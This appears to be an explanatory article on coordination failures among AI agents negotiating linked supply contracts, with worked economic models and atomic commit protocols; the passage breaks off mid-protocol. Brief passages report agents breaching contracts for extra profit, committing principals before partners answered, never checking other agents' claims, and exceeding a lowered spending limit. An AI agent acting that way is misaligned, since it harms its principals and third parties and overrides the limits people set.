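# Coordination failures among many AI agents negotiating interdependent contracts

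## Linked contracts and how one failed deal can undo others

A coordination failure occurs when members of a group end up worse off than they could have been because each of them decided separately. Contracts that depend on one another are prone to such failures. A builder who promises a house by June relies on a merchant's promise of timber in March, and the merchant relies on a sawmill. If the sawmill defaults, the builder's client may lose the house because of a company the client has never heard of. Lawyers and purchasing managers have long handled this problem themselves, but AI agents now do some of the negotiating, each for one party at a time.

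An AI negotiating agent is a software system that bargains over contracts, or carries them out, for a person or organisation, its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the usual design, in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plans a step. Surrounding software carries out the step, for example by sending an offer or querying a stock database, and returns the result to the model, which plans again. A purchasing agent might start with a budget, a quantity, a latest delivery date and a list of terms it may concede. It sends an offer, reads the reply and adjusts, until the two sides agree or one stops. The agent on the other side works from its own instructions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested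 agents that each held documents, credentials and orders the others could not see, and whose principals' interests ranged from shared to opposed.

Agreements between agents may be in ordinary prose or computer code. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares several such forms and cites economists' speculation that agents could sharply cut the cost of making agreements. If that happens, firms will probably write more contracts with more conditions, creating more links that can fail. Some firms already let AI negotiators adjust prices within limits that humans set, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*.

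### Six firms and one order of bicycles

Suppose a city orders bicycles for a public hire scheme. The order sets off a chain of purchases that runs back to a metal mill. The chain has six parties, including the city, linked by five contracts.

| Link | Seller | Buyer | What the seller supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metal mill | Tube maker | Aluminium alloy |
| 2 | Tube maker | Frame builder | Cut tubes |
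| 3 | Frame builder | Assembler | Frames |
| 4 | Assembler | Distributor | Finished bicycles |
| 5 | Distributor | City | Bicycles, delivered and serviced |

Each firm has its own agent, which negotiates only with the firm's immediate neighbours. If all five contracts complete, every firm gains 10 units of money. If the chain collapses, every firm loses 2, the unrecoverable cost of drawings, legal work and machine time. The example is stricter than real life because it gives all six firms equal stakes, allows no replacement supplier and treats the chain as collapsed if even one contract fails. Real firms keep stock and know other suppliers.

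The contracts depend on one another through goods, money, timing and legal terms. The frame builder cannot weld frames without tubes, so a problem at the mill disrupts the firms further down the line. The distributor intends to pay the assembler out of the city's payment, so if the city cancels, the shortfall passes back towards the mill even though every machine in the line still works. Timing can break a link between two solvent and willing firms. For example, the assembler has set aside May for this order and cannot use frames that arrive in July. The distributor may also agree to buy from the assembler only if the city council approves the budget. That makes link 4 a conditional contract, one that binds only if stated events happen.

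Each agent can observe only part of the chain. The mill's agent, for example, has the alloy order but no information about the hire scheme. Suppose the frame builder's agent obtains the right to cancel link 3 free of charge until a week before delivery. Its principal gains because it can switch to a better-paying customer if one turns up. The assembler's agent accepts in return for a lower price, so its principal gains too. Both agents have done their jobs, but the mill, the tube maker, the distributor and the city had no say, and each now runs a higher risk of losing 2 instead of gaining the expected 10. Economists call a cost that a bargain puts on outsiders an externality.

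*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The paper is about agents inside a single organisation, where one management can at least inspect the whole system, but the bicycle line has no single management that can do this.

### Chains, cycles and hubs

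The bicycle order is a linear chain of contracts in which each party needs its neighbours' contracts to go through. Where a failure occurs determines how it affects each party. If the mill at one end fails, everyone else lacks goods, while a cancellation by the city at the other end leaves everyone else without a customer. A failure at link 3 leaves the tube maker with no buyer for its tubes and the assembler with nothing to assemble.

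A cycle is a chain in which the last party gives to the first, so every party both gives and receives. For example, three firms might swap warehouse space without cash. Ash lends a depot to Birch, Birch lends one to Cedar, and Cedar lends one to Ash. If the handovers are simultaneous, a refusal leaves all three firms where they started. If they happen in turn, Birch can take Ash's depot and then keep its own. Cedar, having received no depot, then has no reason to lend one to Ash, so Ash gets nothing in return for the depot it lent.

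In a hub, one party has contracts with many others who have none with each other. For example, the mill might supply forty tube makers. If one tube maker drops out, the mill loses an order and the other thirty-nine are barely affected, but if the mill drops out, all forty contracts fail, along with any others that depend on them. Supply networks usually mix these shapes, and the same mill can be both the centre of a hub and the first firm in forty separate chains.

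### From offer to performance

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, divide a contract's life into two games. In the negotiation game, two agents exchange messages until they reach a contract or give up. In the performance game they act step by step, amid prices and losses that they cannot fully predict. The contract itself works as a limit on behaviour. It picks out the pairs of strategies for which

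P(the terms hold) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the probability of violation that the definition tolerates. This suits two parties. Nothing in it makes them choose ε with a third firm in mind.

Two stages are too few for linked contracts, because a lot of damage occurs after the parties agree but before they are legally committed. Link 3, between the frame builder and the assembler, passes through four stages.

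A deal begins with an offer. Either side can drop it, usually losing little more than time. In a chain of contracts, however, dropping an offer can matter more if an assembler's agent has already quoted a distributor a price that assumes it.

A provisional agreement settles the terms but still lets either side leave. Other firms start to rely on it, so the tube maker reserves machine time and the assembler turns away other work. If the frame builder then withdraws, it breaches no contract, and the others ordinarily have no claim for what they spent. House sales in England spend months at this stage. *Home buying and selling reform* (2025), a consultation by the British housing ministry (MHCLG), points out that buyers and sellers can withdraw at any time between the accepted offer and the exchange of contracts, often at significant cost to the other side. The government's *Home buying and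 selling reform roadmap* (2026) lists weak commitment until late in the process as one cause of avoidable failures.

After contracts are exchanged in a house sale, neither party can withdraw without breach or penalty. A chain of contracts is at risk when neighbouring links become binding at different times. Suppose the assembler has committed itself to the distributor while its frame contract is still provisional. If the frame builder leaves, the assembler owes bicycles that it cannot build, and must pay damages or buy frames at whatever price it can find. A conditional contract with the distributor would have protected the assembler but made the distributor's own position less certain. A withdrawal penalty, a sum fixed in advance that a party pays to leave, would have made leaving more expensive for the frame builder, but it might not have covered the losses further along the chain.

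Agents may well commit their principals in the wrong order. In tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, lead agents routinely submitted finished work before other agents had answered their requests, and did so more often in larger teams. The tests used joint reports and similar tasks, not a chain of supply contracts, but if the assembler's agent behaved the same way, it would close link 4 while link 3 was still open.

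Once the firms have begun cutting metal, shipping and paying, a failure leaves work half done. The tube maker is left with tubes in a size that no other customer wants. The usual legal remedy is money, but it arrives late, and the firm that owes it may have none. Reid and colleagues add that a firm cannot unilaterally reverse a commitment to another company. By the time it notices a mistake, the other company may have shipped goods, allocated stock or committed its own subcontractors.

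A failed deal can also expose gaps in other contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann call a contract incomplete if it leaves several courses of action open, or if unanticipated events make its terms impossible to meet. A failure two links away is likely to be such an event, since neither of the negotiating agents could see deals that far from their own.

### Failed talks, breaks and cascades

A city could end up without bicycles for several reasons, one of which is that two agents never reached an agreement. If no firm had spent anything in anticipation, all six are in the same position as before. Failing to agree can be the right result. When frames cost more to make than the assembler can afford to pay, a deal would only have moved the loss from one firm to another. Counting every failed negotiation as a coordination failure would therefore exaggerate the problem.

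A break is the failure of one link for a reason unrelated to the other links, such as a fire in the frame builder's workshop. A cascade is the failure of further links that would have succeeded had the first not broken. Whether a break becomes a cascade depends on slack. An assembler with two months' frames in store, or a second builder on call, can still deliver on time after the fire. The six-firm example has no slack by design, so every break in it becomes a cascade.

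Cascades are hard to identify in records because the definition depends on whether the later deals would have succeeded otherwise. Suppose the price of aluminium doubles overnight, and the mill, the tube maker and the frame builder all withdraw by noon. Three links have failed on one day, as they might have if the mill had defaulted and the others had followed, but here each firm would have withdrawn regardless of the others. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or shock breaks several links at once. It needs different remedies, since having a second frame builder helps if a fire stops the first but not if a price rise ruins both.

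Real events can combine the two. Reid and colleagues describe how a large group of agents can respond to one signal in the same way, and how their combined action can then become a new signal that triggers another response. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly cut the value of US shares by about $1 trillion. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, though they did not use language models.

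### Why kidney exchange and house sales are useful comparisons

There are almost no direct records of long chains of contracts between AI agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another, and that outward-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks under strict controls. Two older systems show what can happen when linked promises fail.

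Kidney exchanges and home sales both link deals between separate parties, with real stakes and failures that an observer can count. In kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is a poor biological match receives a kidney from a stranger, and the patient's own donor gives to another patient with the same problem. Doctors arrange these donations in cycles, or in chains that start with a donor who has no particular recipient. In housing, a family often needs the money from its old home to pay for the new one, so one sale depends on another. Both systems differ from a chain of AI agents in ways that affect almost every figure we might borrow from them.

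A house sale takes around 120 days on average from accepted offer to completion, according to the *Home buying and selling reform roadmap*, so a solicitor who hears of a problem may still have weeks to rescue the chain. Agents could settle all five bicycle contracts in minutes, and a failure can then spread before a human has read the first alert. But faster settlement also leaves less time for a buyer to lose a job or a firm to lose its credit, and an agent could start looking for a new frame builder immediately. Housing records cannot show which effect is larger.

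House buyers and kidney donors are also distinct people who often withdraw for unrelated reasons, whereas agents may be copies of one model. Reid and colleagues note that firms that have never coordinated are likely to rent from the same few providers, and a flaw then recurs in every copy. If the model misreads a clause about delivery dates, several contracts in the bicycle chain can fail on the same day. Failure rates from the older systems could miss this danger, although those systems also have some common causes of failure, such as a jump in mortgage rates that affects many buyers at once.

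The parties' motives also differ. A kidney donor usually acts out of attachment to a particular patient, and nearly every country forbids payment. House sales are more commercial, but the people in them still want somewhere to live. An AI agent acts on its instructions and whatever tendencies its training produced, and the threat of dismissal or personal liability does not restrain it as it would an employee. The principal can lose a lot but may learn of a breach only afterwards. Sajja and Zimmermann observed agents violating contracts for extra profit even when the terms were easy to meet. Failing to check information may matter as much as breaching contracts for profit. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. An agent that receives a false message that the tubes have shipped may pass it on without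 the kind of check a house buyer's solicitor makes on the title.

The last large difference is legal standing. A kidney donor can refuse surgery up to the last moment and no court will order it, so the donor's promise is never binding. A commercial contract can bind the parties before either performs it, and AI agents can now commit their principals to one. The main international template is the Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), which has force only where a state enacts it. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed its formation, and it treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, a system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, even if the result is unexpected.

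In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit halfway through the talks. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Such disputes are rare when people sign their own contracts.

The Model Law includes an optional article for some such cases. Under it, the other party may not rely on an agent's action that the agent's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This relief applies only between the two parties to one contract. If the assembler escapes link 4 because its agent agreed to an absurd price, the distributor may still owe bicycles to the city.

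Firms can also write their own rules. The working draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome. One compares the agent's action with limits stated in the contract, another with what the parties could reasonably expect, and the third with the settings the agent's user chose. The two parties to each contract along a chain would choose their own definition, so an action that releases a firm from one contract could leave it fully liable under the next.

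## Economic models of chain failure and withdrawal

The simplest estimate of how often a chain fails assumes that links fail independently. If each link survives with probability p, a chain of n links survives with probability pⁿ, because all n have to survive. At p = 0.95, the five contracts of the bicycle order all complete about 77% of the time. A chain of fourteen links is more likely to fail than to complete, and a chain of twenty completes only about 36% of the time. For a 20-link chain to be 90% reliable, each link would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

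*Networks and Economic Fragility* (Elliott and Golub, 2022) applies the same formula to firms that supply one another in a line. It traces the formula to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, small differences in reliability lead to large differences in output when production takes many steps.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how far failures spread. With a 5% risk on each link, an average of 0.25 of the bicycle order's five links break on their own. But any break brings down all five, so an average of 1.13 links fail, and cascades cause more than three-quarters of these failures.

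These figures assume that nobody can repair a broken link. If the agents replaced half the partners who dropped out in time, p would rise to 0.975. A five-link chain would then be completed 88% of the time and a twenty-link chain 60%. The formula also assigns no value to a partly completed chain, which fits the bicycles but not kidney chains, where the transplants already done keep their value.

### When links fail together

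Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI agents, since many of them may run on the same model. A shared fault can make a single chain more reliable, however, if it replaces some of the independent failures. Suppose each link still fails 5% of the time, but 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a fault that breaks every link at once, such as a bad update to a model that all the agents use. A five-link chain then survives with probability 0.98 × (0.95/0.98)⁵, or about 84%, compared with 77% if all failures were independent. One broken link is enough to collapse the chain, so for the same average number of breaks, the chain survives more often when they coincide. If the shared fault is added to the existing 5% risk, survival falls slightly, to 76%.

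If links fail independently, about 23 out of 100 separate five-link chains will collapse, and the chance of all 100 collapsing is negligible. If the shared fault accounts for part of each link's 5% failure rate, only about 14 chains collapse in an ordinary period, but all 100 collapse in one period out of fifty. An average failure rate taken from ordinary periods would make the system with the shared fault look safer.

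Backups also help less when they can fail from the same cause as the original supplier. Elliott and Golub study a final firm that buys a part from an intermediate firm, which buys from a firm further upstream. Each firm escapes shocks with probability 0.7. They then add a second supplier at each stage and vary what the suppliers have in common. The table gives the chance, calculated from their formulas, that the final firm can produce.

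| Arrangement | Final firm can produce |
|---|---|
| One supplier at each stage | 34% |
| Two suppliers for each firm, all shocks separate | 61% |
| Two suppliers, but both intermediate firms use the same upstream pair | 58% |
| Two suppliers, but some firms share a region and its shocks | 48% |
| Same upstream pair and shared regions | 34% |

In the last row, the two suppliers at each stage always fail together, so the backups add nothing. AI agents that share a model provider could also fail together, like suppliers in the same region.

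### What a withdrawal costs everyone else

So far p has been a fixed number, like the chance of a fire. But many links fail because one party decides to withdraw, and that decision depends on what withdrawing costs.

Suppose the frame builder's agent finds another customer. Let v be the profit from the new deal after subtracting the 2 units already spent on the bicycle order. The frame builder earns 10 if it stays, so without a penalty its agent leaves whenever v is above 10. Each of the other five firms then loses 2 instead of gaining 10, which costs them 60 in total. The six firms as a group gain from the withdrawal only if v is above 70. If v is between 10 and 70, the agent leaves even though the group is worse off.

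Freedom to leave can make every firm worse off on average, even though each firm that leaves gains by doing so. Suppose each of six firms has an independent 5% chance of receiving an outside offer worth 20, and accepts it if it comes. The chance that all six stay is about 74%, and each firm's expected payoff is 7.9, compared with 10 if they had all agreed to refuse such offers.

One remedy is to make a firm that leaves compensate the firms it has contracts with. The frame builder would owe 12 each to the tube maker and the assembler, 24 in total, and would leave only for an offer above 34. This still deters too little, because the frame builder would accept offers between 34 and 70, even though leaving for them would be harmful overall. The mill and the city, at the ends of the chain, have only one neighbour each, so either would owe just 12 and would leave for any offer above 22.

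Damages deter withdrawal enough if they pass along the whole chain. When the frame builder leaves, the assembler has to compensate the distributor, and the distributor has to compensate the city. The assembler therefore needs 36 from the frame builder, of which it keeps 12 and pays 24 to the distributor, which keeps 12 and pays 12 to the city. The frame builder also owes the tube maker 24, half of which goes to the mill. It pays 60 in all, so it leaves only if v is above 70. For this to work whichever firm leaves, each contract needs two different sums.

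| Link | Seller leaves and pays the buyer | Buyer leaves and pays the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1: mill and tube maker | 60 | 12 |
| 2: tube maker and frame builder | 48 | 24 |
| 3: frame builder and assembler | 36 | 36 |
| 4: assembler and distributor | 24 | 48 |
| 5: distributor and city | 12 | 60 |

A penalty of this size is better than a ban on leaving because, if the frame builder receives an offer worth 100, it can pay the other firms their 60 and still come out 30 ahead.

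However, to set the sums on link 3, two agents have to know how many firms are on either side of them in the chain and what each could lose, and in the bicycle example neither agent has that information. Courts can work out losses afterwards, but the frame builder's agent decides beforehand, and if it expects to pay 24, it will act as though the penalty were 24. Commercial contracts also often exclude indirect losses, and courts in many countries reduce or reject agreed sums that look out of proportion to the contract.

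Solvency also limits the effect of penalties. A frame builder with only 30 to lose will leave for any offer above 40, whatever its contracts say. The assembler also has to pass compensation on. If it received 36 and kept it all, it would end up with 34 from the collapse compared with 10 from a completed order, and its agent would have a reason to provoke the frame builder into leaving. Even when compensation is correct, a firm that is sure of recovering its costs has less reason to keep them down. How strongly real parties respond to penalties is an empirical question that can't be answered from these calculations.

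### Holdout and the value of waiting

Before anyone signs, each firm can block the whole order, and its agent can use this to demand a larger share. Suppose the completed chain is worth 60. If one agent insists on 12 and the other five settle for 9.6 each, the first agent's firm gets more than an equal share. If all six insist on 12, their demands total 72 and there is no deal. Economists call it holdout when a party whose consent is essential withholds it to get better terms.

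The problem grows with the number of parties. Suppose each agent makes a single demand, either 8 or 12 with equal probability, without knowing the others' demands. Two firms sharing 20 fail to agree only if both demand 12, which happens a quarter of the time. Six firms sharing 60 fail if four or more demand 12, which happens 34% of the time. Real negotiations have several rounds, so agents can lower their demands. A rival frame builder willing to work for 10 would also undercut one that held out for 12. Holdout is therefore worst when time is short and a firm is hard to replace.

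The problem also gets worse when neighbouring contracts bind at different times. Suppose the assembler and the distributor have already committed to deliver bicycles, with damages that pass along the chain, but the frame contract is still open. If the frame builder refuses to sign, the assembler loses its own 12 and owes the distributor 24, so it would give up as much as 36 to get the frames. Damages that discourage firms from leaving signed contracts thus strengthen the bargaining position of a firm that has not yet signed.

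Agents may also hold back simply because a better offer might arrive, not to extract concessions. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives an example with one buyer and one seller of a service. The buyer's best outside price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller's best outside offer anywhere from 0 to 110. By waiting, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to receive 55. The buyer will not commit to paying more than 50 and the seller will not commit to accepting less than 55, so no fully binding contract suits them both.

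Each party would like to keep the other's offer as a fallback while it looks for a better one. A binding contract rules this out, and a promise that either party can drop without penalty offers no security.

### Levelled commitment contracts

Sandholm and Lesser's solution is a contract that either side can leave by paying the other a penalty. They call it a levelled commitment contract because the size of the penalties sets the level of commitment. Very high penalties make the contract effectively binding, while zero penalties are equivalent to having no contract. They first analysed the idea for automated negotiators in the 1990s, in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, and Mitsubishi later applied it to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

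The usual alternative to a levelled commitment contract is a conditional contract, but Sandholm and Lesser see several difficulties with using conditional contracts for software agents. The principal may not know all the relevant events, or may find it too laborious to program them in. There can be too many combinations of events to write down. If only one party can observe an event, it may lie about whether the event happened. A levelled commitment contract avoids these problems because each agent decides for itself whether leaving is worth the penalty.

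In their example, the price is 52.5. The buyer can leave by paying a penalty of 30, and the seller by paying 20. The seller must decide first, and neither side knows the other's outside offer. If the seller stays, the buyer will leave only if it finds a price below 22.5, because that price plus the penalty would total less than 52.5. The chance of this is 22.5%.

A naive seller would leave for any outside offer above 72.5, the contract price plus its penalty. A strategic seller also considers that the buyer might leave first. In that case the seller would be free to take its outside offer and would collect 30 instead of paying 20. With an outside offer of w, the seller therefore leaves only if

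w − 20 > 0.225 × (w + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which means that w has to exceed about 87. A seller with an offer of 80 stays and hopes that the buyer will go. Both sides can reason like this when they decide simultaneously, and as a result some contracts survive that the two parties would do better to end.

Even so, the contract lowers the buyer's expected cost from 50 to about 45.8 and raises the seller's expected income from 55 to about 61.7. Sandholm and Lesser prove more generally that a levelled commitment contract can be better for both parties than any fully binding contract, if outside offers have limits and there is some chance of a sufficiently good one.

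The same contract looks much less attractive in a chain. The seller stays about 79% of the time and the buyer then stays 77.5% of the time, so the contract survives only about 61% of the time. If five links had these odds and any withdrawal broke the chain, the chain would complete about 9% of the time. The penalties are right for two parties with no one depending on them, and two agents bargaining over link 3 would have every reason to choose theirs in the same way. The reluctance to leave first is a defect for the two parties, but it would help the rest of the chain.

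The procedure for leaving seems to matter less than the penalties. Sandholm and Lesser compare rules under which the parties decide in turn or simultaneously, and under which both or neither pay if both leave. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, find that the different procedures all give the two parties the same expected total once they have chosen the best price and penalties for each procedure. This equivalence requires the parties to be risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains. A small firm that one bad contract could bankrupt is unlikely to be risk neutral.

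The results also depend on both sides knowing the odds of each outside offer. Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which the seller misjudges these odds. The seller gives up a fallback worth 55 to sign a contract at 60, which the buyer can leave by paying 10. The buyer's outside prices range from 0 to 100, but the seller believes they range from 50 to 150 and so expects the buyer never to leave. The buyer leaves half the time, when the seller's fallback is no longer worth anything, and the seller receives 35 on average instead of the expected 60. An agent that misjudges the market could sign many such contracts before its principal noticed.

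### One withdrawal leading to another

When agents hold several contracts, one withdrawal can change the value of the rest. Sandholm and Lesser point out that if one agent leaves a contract, a second may find it worthwhile to leave a different one, and so on. Penalties negotiated separately for each link may also fail to compensate firms in the middle of the chain. Suppose every contract in the bicycle order carries a penalty of 12. The frame builder withdraws and pays the assembler 12. Without frames, the assembler pays 12 to leave its contract with the distributor, which pays 12 to leave its contract with the city. The city has recovered its loss, but the assembler and the distributor have passed on everything they received and are each 12 worse off than if the order had gone through.

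Agents can also get stuck in a loop, repeatedly leaving a contract and signing an equivalent one. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time. These rule out endless loops among short-sighted agents only if the penalties depend at least partly on a common clock. If each contract counts time from its own signature, every new contract starts again at the low penalty. In a chain, a common schedule would also help by making neighbouring links expensive to leave at about the same time.

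*Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 2001) reports simulations of such contracts. The agents made sequences of contracts. Some were selfish while others tried to maximise the group's welfare, and some looked ahead while others considered only the next step. With low penalties, short-sighted selfish agents reached a higher total welfare than short-sighted cooperative ones, and reached it sooner. The size of the penalty made less difference to agents that looked ahead.

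Cheap withdrawal may help the group when agents can contract repeatedly, because leaving a mediocre deal can be a step towards a better one. But a bicycle assembler that has set aside May for the order is much less able to start over. The simulations also used programmed strategies, which a language model may not follow, so they do not estimate how often language-model agents would set off a cascade.

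### Sudden collapse in supply networks

Real firms usually need several inputs and have more than one possible supplier for each. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) model a large network of such firms in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*. Each firm needs m different inputs, all essential and made to order, and has s possible suppliers for each (s is n in the paper). Each supply relationship works with probability x, which they call its strength. A relationship can fail because of a late shipment, a misunderstood specification or a lack of credit, for example.

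Let r be the probability that a supplier is able to produce. It delivers successfully if it can produce and the relationship works, which has probability xr. All s suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − xr)ˢ. Since the firm needs at least one success for every input, the probability that it can produce is

R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)ˢ)ᵐ.

The calculation starts with firms that buy only standard goods, for which r = 1. The result for their customers becomes r for the next tier, and so on down the network. With one input and one supplier, the formula reduces to multiplying by x at each tier, the same calculation as pⁿ.

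With two or more inputs and two or more suppliers of each, the model predicts that production in very deep networks suddenly falls to zero below a critical strength. For two inputs and two suppliers of each, the critical strength is 27/32, or about 0.84. The share of firms that can produce drops from about 79% just above that value to almost none just below it. The table shows how the effect builds up with depth.

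| Strength of each relationship | 5 tiers | 10 tiers | 15 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | under 0.1% |

At a strength of 0.90, backups almost cancel the effect of depth, but at 0.80 each tier is slightly less reliable than the last, and the losses compound until the backups are failing too. A drop from 0.85 to 0.80 is therefore a moderate setback in a five-tier network but a disaster in a fifteen-tier one. Some real networks are deep enough for this to matter. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota mapped its suppliers to the tenth tier and identified 400,000 items, and according to Elliott and colleagues it had still not finished.

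Elliott and colleagues prove that a planner in their model always keeps well away from the critical strength, because close to it a little extra spending on reliability brings a very large return. Firms that decide separately may not, and the basic reason is that each considers only its own gain. In the bicycle order, suppose the frame builder could raise the reliability of one link from 0.95 to 0.99 at a cost of 1. The whole chain's chance of completion would rise from 77.4% to 80.6%, which is worth 0.39 to each firm and about 2.3 to all six. The frame builder would not pay for the improvement, although the group would gain more than twice the cost.

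In the full model, a firm's incentive to invest also depends on its suppliers. Stronger relationships are of little use if the suppliers are very unreliable, and if they are very reliable, the firm can invest less in its own relationships and still expect one working supplier for each input. Firms invest enough to stay safe when production is highly profitable relative to the cost of good relationships, and invest nothing when it is barely profitable. Over a range in between, their separate choices leave the network almost exactly at the critical strength. The network copes well with isolated accidents there, but even a small weakening of all relationships at once makes production collapse. Elliott and colleagues find that this can happen even if firms know such a shock is possible, because each leaves others to pay for prevention.

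They give slower commercial courts and tighter credit as examples of shocks that slightly weaken every relationship. An update that made a popular AI model a little worse at interpreting specifications could have the same effect. No single contract would look badly run, and testing agents in pairs might show only a slightly higher error rate.

How well this applies to contracts between AI agents depends mainly on the shape of the network and how easily firms can switch suppliers. If each firm needs only one made-to-order input, the sudden drop disappears. With two possible suppliers of that input, production in a very deep network is zero below a strength of 0.5 and rises gradually above it. The bicycle order as described is a single chain of suppliers with no backups, so the pⁿ calculation suits it better. A real assembler also needs wheels, brakes and saddles, which brings it closer to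 the full model.

The drop also disappears when firms can buy everything on a spot market, where they deal only with suppliers known to be able to produce. With two inputs, two suppliers of each and a strength of 0.80, a firm then succeeds 92% of the time however deep the network is. AI agents could make some trade more like a spot market by finding working substitutes within minutes, but they can do little about parts that take months to design and test. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that firms need several quarters to adjust their supply relationships, and describe how two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants. Faster negotiation would have helped only if another factory had been able to make the parts.

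## All-or-nothing protocols and what their proofs guarantee

Penalties and backup suppliers can make broken links rarer. Atomic protocols instead try to limit the harm when a link does break, by arranging a set of transfers so that either all of them take place or none does. Surgeons can do this by operating on every donor in a kidney exchange at the same time. Computers have to send messages one after another, so a protocol needs rules for what happens if someone stops halfway.

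### Two-phase commit

Database designers met this problem early, because a single operation may change records on several machines. Their classic solution is two-phase commit, which *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes. In the first phase, a single coordinator asks every participant to prepare. A participant can still refuse, for any reason. If it agrees, it saves its part of the work, reports that it is prepared and gives up the right to back out alone. In the second phase, the coordinator tells everyone to commit if all of them have prepared. If any participant has refused or taken too long, the coordinator tells everyone to abort.

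With N participants, this takes 3N − 1 messages when nothing goes wrong, or 17 for the six parties to the bicycle order. To prepare, each party would set aside money or machine time. A single decision would then make all five contracts binding, so the assembler could no longer be committed to the distributor while the frame builder was still free to leave.

The protocol is weakest between its two phases. If the coordinator crashes after all six parties have prepared, none of them can tell whether it had decided to commit or abort. A firm that goes ahead may be building for a cancelled order, and one that leaves may be breaking a contract the others already treat as final. All six have to wait until somebody repairs the coordinator, and in the meantime the assembler cannot sell its May capacity to anyone else.

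Appointing a replacement coordinator is difficult because the first one may only be slow, and participants could then receive orders from two machines acting as coordinator. Gray and Lamport's remedy, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do, so three coordinators can tolerate one failure and five can tolerate two. A crashed participant can also delay the protocol. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a three-phase version that adds another round of messages to handle this, but prefers two-phase commit with each participant running on a group of machines that hold copies of the same data.

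No remedy is complete. Gray and Lamport cite a classic theorem that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress when even one machine may fail. They also assume that a failed machine stops and never does anything incorrect. That is reasonable inside one company's data centre, but among six firms, an agent might report that it is prepared and then sell the same machine time to someone else.

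### Sagas

Keeping everyone prepared during a long job ties up their resources until it ends. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into steps that each take effect immediately, and giving each step a compensating step that makes up for it. If the first three steps succeed and the fourth fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

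*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In one example, agents book a flight and a hotel separately, the flight falls through, and the hotel booking stays active because no agent connects the two. SagaLLM records which steps depend on which and cancels the hotel. Chang and Geng chose sagas because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked. With sagas, however, outsiders can see and act on a step that the system later reverses.

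Compensation also rarely restores the original position. The trip in *Atomix* (2026) includes a refundable hold on a flight, a hotel room with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email that cannot be unsent. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent's task that rollback or compensation must leave no invalid side effects after a failure, but no system could meet that standard for the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

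An alternative is to delay actions that cannot be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes software that lets an agent work on reversible local copies and holds back its external actions, such as messages and payments, until it has checked the task as a whole. *Atomix* also withholds irreversible actions until it is safe to settle them.

This works well for a trip, where the email can go last. In a production chain, the irreversible work often comes first. The tube maker has to cut the tubes before the frame builder can weld them, and cut tubes cannot become stock lengths again. If the frame builder then fails, a saga can cancel the later contracts and return any money the recipients still have, but somebody has to bear the cost of the cut tubes.

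### A swap among three strangers

Two-phase commit and sagas both assume that participants carry out their instructions. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) describes a protocol for parties who trust neither each other nor a middleman. The protocol uses blockchains, which are shared records of ownership that no single party can alter. Programs stored on a blockchain can hold assets in escrow and release them under fixed conditions.

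Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoins. Alice wants the car but has only alt-coins, Herlihy's name for another cryptocurrency. Bob will exchange bitcoins for alt-coins. The three can trade in a cycle in which Alice pays Bob, Bob pays Carol, and Carol gives Alice the car. Herlihy assumes that their state registers car titles on a blockchain.

The protocol relies on a hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Alice chooses a secret number s and publishes h = H(s), so anyone who later sees s can check that it matches h. Each escrow program has a hash lock, which releases the asset only if the recipient supplies s. If the recipient hasn't done so by a time limit, the owner can take the asset back. Let Δ be long enough for one party to change a blockchain and for another to notice. The swap has six steps.

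1. Alice puts her alt-coins in escrow for Bob, with hash lock h and a time limit of 6Δ.
2. Bob sees this and puts his bitcoins in escrow for Carol, with the same hash lock and a limit of 5Δ.
3. Carol sees Bob's escrow and puts the car's title in escrow for Alice, again with h, and a limit of 4Δ.
4. Alice sends s to Carol's escrow program and receives the title. Carol can now see s.
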